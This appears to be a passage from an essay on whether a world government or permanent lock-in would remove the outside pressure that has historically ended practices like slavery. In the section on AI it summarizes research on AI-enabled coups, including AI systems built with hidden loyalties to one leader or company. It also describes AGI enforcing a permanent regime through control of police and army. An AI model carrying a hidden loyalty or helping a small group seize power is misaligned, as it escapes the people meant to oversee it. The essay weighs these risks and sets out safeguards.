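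A future with many powers could have a similar problem. Forethought suggests that once people have settled other star systems, each system may be so easy to defend that nobody can conquer it. Settlers could still exchange messages and learn how other societies live, but outsiders could do little to force a slaveholding planet to change.

A single order could also be loose enough to leave its member countries some independence. *The time of perils* (2025) argues that several leading theories of international relations predict some form of global governance if humanity survives, and that it would considerably reduce the risk of extinction. By that account, a system that reduces the risk of extinction could also remove the outsiders who have helped to end bad practices.

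### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a totalitarian world state, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, could be extremely durable. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were most secure while millions of their people were starving. Change came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth.

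Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith mainly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian government can cut its officials off from such comparisons, as Albania did and North Korea does. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it falls behind until its neighbors can overthrow it at little risk. A world government would avoid this dilemma, because its officials would have no better country to look at and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

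A world of three equally oppressive states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. On this argument, having several countries helps only if some are freer than others.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if it drops to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most about a 20 percent chance, since 20 percent of 25 percent is already 5 percent. He acknowledged that his estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

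The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy but might decay, and that no free countries would then be left to help.

There is little historical evidence for Caplan's view. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because events in each country affected the others. His mechanism also works best against injustices that make a country poor. Soviet officials could see that their system produced less than its rivals, but a Liverpool slave trader in 1790 had no such reason for doubt because his business was flourishing. If a future world state maintained a profitable injustice, competition from other countries might not have corrected it even if those countries still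 existed.

### What AI would change

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because he thought the real danger to such regimes came from secret doubters near the top. He worried more about technology that could keep doubters from power, such as brain scans, or keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

AI could also free rulers from their dependence on soldiers and officials, a weakness every government so far has had. In 1887 Brazilian officers asked to be excused from hunting runaway slaves. In 1802 Black generals serving under Leclerc in Saint-Domingue changed sides, and France lost the colony the next year. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize power without such people. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company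 could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the takeover and design weapons.

Keeping power for centuries is a different problem, which Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address in *AGI and Lock-in* (summarized by Forethought). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In their scenario, a dominant power would train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the original copy would check that they still had the same goals, as if Americans could ask James Madison what the Constitution meant.

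Other technologies could remove the remaining sources of change. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, every member of the Politburo and every police officer could have been a copy of him. A government that could design its citizens would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. A ruler secure for 10 years could use the time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on whether the risk of losing power shrinks from one stage to the next. Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and carries a 10 percent risk that the regime falls. After ten stages, or 10,230 years, the chance that it is still in power is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and it will fall eventually. But if the risk halves at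 each stage, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the chance that it never falls is about 81 percent.

AI could also create the world state. Bostrom suggested this route to Caplan, who answered that modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) think it could happen if AI speeds up its own development enough. The first project to build AGI might then gain a large enough lead to disarm every other country, and the project's board would in practice become the world's government. They acknowledge that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. *How to make the future better* describes a slower route, in which one country claims the resources of the solar system and outgrows the others without fighting them.

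The technical case for permanent lock-in depends on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Engineers cannot currently guarantee that an AI system will keep its goals for a year, let alone a million. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularize the idea, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the argument in more detail, but the machines it describes do not exist. Forethought also concedes that a world dictator might give up power or reconsider his values. Few dictators have done so when nothing forced them to, and one who controlled the whole world would never have to hear an opposing view.

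### Reforms that needed outsiders

Outsiders ended some practices that were under no threat from within. Brazilian planters were buying slaves in record numbers until British warships entered Brazil's harbors, and only total defeat ended the dictatorships in Germany and Japan. Even reformers with strong local support often needed help from abroad, as black South Africans did against apartheid.

But most of this evidence concerns when a practice ended, so it cannot show that the practice would have lasted forever without outside pressure. Brazil would probably have closed its slave trade by 1900 even without the Royal Navy, though the people shipped in the meantime would have suffered terribly. The option value argument is about millions of years, so in principle it can still hold despite a delay of a century or two.

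A delay in reform can become permanent if rulers lock in their institutions. Suppose a society has a 5 percent chance of ending a bad practice in any decade by itself and a 15 percent chance with outside pressure. The practice eventually ends in both cases, after an average of 200 years without outside pressure and about 67 years with it. But if rulers gain the means to make their institutions permanent after 50 years, the chance that reform comes first is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent without outside pressure and 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56 percent with it.

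### Reforms that began at home

Outsiders' opposition to a practice has often come from reform in their own country. Britain banned its own slave trade without being forced to by a foreign power, and only then sent ships against other countries' slave trades. The American officials who gave Japanese wives equal rights came from a country whose women had campaigned for decades to win the vote. The pattern is weaker for sati, which Britain never practiced. Still, most of the successful coercion was against slavery, and those campaigns began with people who had first changed their own country.

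Outsiders have also spread and protected bad practices. Napoleon's army restored slavery in Guadeloupe, British officials in Northern Nigeria obstructed runaway slaves, and Soviet troops kept East Germany's Communists in power. A world without outside powers would be free of that kind of interference too.

Rivalry between countries can give them a reason to keep a practice. When Britain left the slave trade, other countries' traders took over a substantial part of it. A world government could have closed every port at once. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar point about space, where one group that refuses to hold back can defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint. A world government would be better placed than rival countries to end harms that competition causes, if its rulers wanted to.

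### One attempt or many?

A skeptic can reply that Britain could go first only because there were many countries. Suppose each of 20 countries has a 10 percent chance of abolishing a practice in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent, and that country can then set an example for the others or send a fleet to coerce them. A single world state with the same odds would have only a 10 percent chance of abolishing the practice that century.

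This is a good reply, but it applies to bad practices as well. With twenty countries, there are also more chances that one will invent something terrible and spread it by conquest. European empires carried slavery across the Atlantic for three centuries before any of them turned against it. Whether having many countries helps therefore depends on which ideas spread. The history of slavery suggests that reform can eventually succeed, but gives little reason to expect it to happen quickly.

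The reply also treats a country as the smallest unit that can reform itself, but the Brazilian province of Ceará ended slavery four years before the rest of Brazil. A world state could get many attempts at reform per century if it let its regions differ. The 20-country calculation is therefore a stronger argument against uniform rule than against world government.

The date when a single order forms also matters. A world government founded in 1750 would almost certainly have allowed slavery, since nearly every powerful state did, while one founded in 1950 would have banned it. Nobody today can be sure which accepted practices will look as bad in 200 years, which is a good reason to keep some countries independent for as long as possible.

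### Substitutes for outside powers

The most direct protection is to have no world state, which is what Caplan recommends. The cost is that separate governments may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the change in expected value is

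(1.00 − 0.99) × 100 + 1.00 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the loss in quality. If the risk of extinction were 10 percent, the gain would be 10 and the world government would be worth having. The example shows that preventing extinction can lose more value than it gains, but all its numbers are invented. Forethought claims more broadly that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

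If a single world order comes about anyway, a federal division of power could recreate outside powers within it. The American federal government acted as an outside power toward the Southern states when it broke the Ku Klux Klan and again when it enforced the Voting Rights Act. But it failed to protect Black Southerners for most of the century in between, because Northern voters had lost interest. A federation can also close off refuge, as the US Constitution did before the Civil War by requiring free states to return runaway slaves. A world federation would protect people better if its members could set their own laws and had to admit anyone who wanted to move in.

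MacAskill and Hadshar want several democratic governments to share control of the first AGI project, so that each can check the others. In their simplified model, a democracy has a 20 percent chance of a leader with authoritarian impulses. If a seizure of power required four governments to join in, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This assumes the four are independent. If there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis that pushes all four toward a seizure, the overall risk is at least 5 percent, more than thirty times as high. In a comment on the proposal, Ebenezer Dukakis raised a similar concern that failures could happen together, since people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. Sharing control is still much safer than leaving it to one leader, but probably not more than a hundred times safer.

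Protected dissent has the best historical record. British abolitionists won because they could publish, petition and vote, and they lost ground in the 1790s when fear of revolution made any reform suspect. But dissent helps victims only if somebody cares about them, and the victims may have no vote themselves. MacAskill and Hadshar note that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent animals, digital minds or people not yet born. Dissenters also need protection from the government they criticize. A ruler with a loyal AI police force could withdraw that protection more easily than one who depends on human officers.

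Expiring constitutions would force later generations to reconsider the rules. Forethought proposes that major treaties on digital rights and space lapse unless governments renew them. MacAskill and Hadshar's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began under an interim agreement in 1964 and got a permanent one in 1973. In an older example, the US Constitution stopped Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, and Congress banned them from the first day it could. The deadline made the question unavoidable, though it also helped that Virginia slaveholders, who had slaves to sell, stood to gain from the ban. The Constitution set no such date for slavery itself, which ended only after a war.

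An expiry date works only if somebody can make the rulers respect it. Intelsat's members were independent governments that could have refused to continue, and Congress in 1808 answered to voters. A world government with its own AI army could ignore the deadline. Its founders might build an AGI to enforce the deadline, using the same methods that could keep a dictator in power. They would have to trust that they had written the rule correctly, because nobody outside could correct it.
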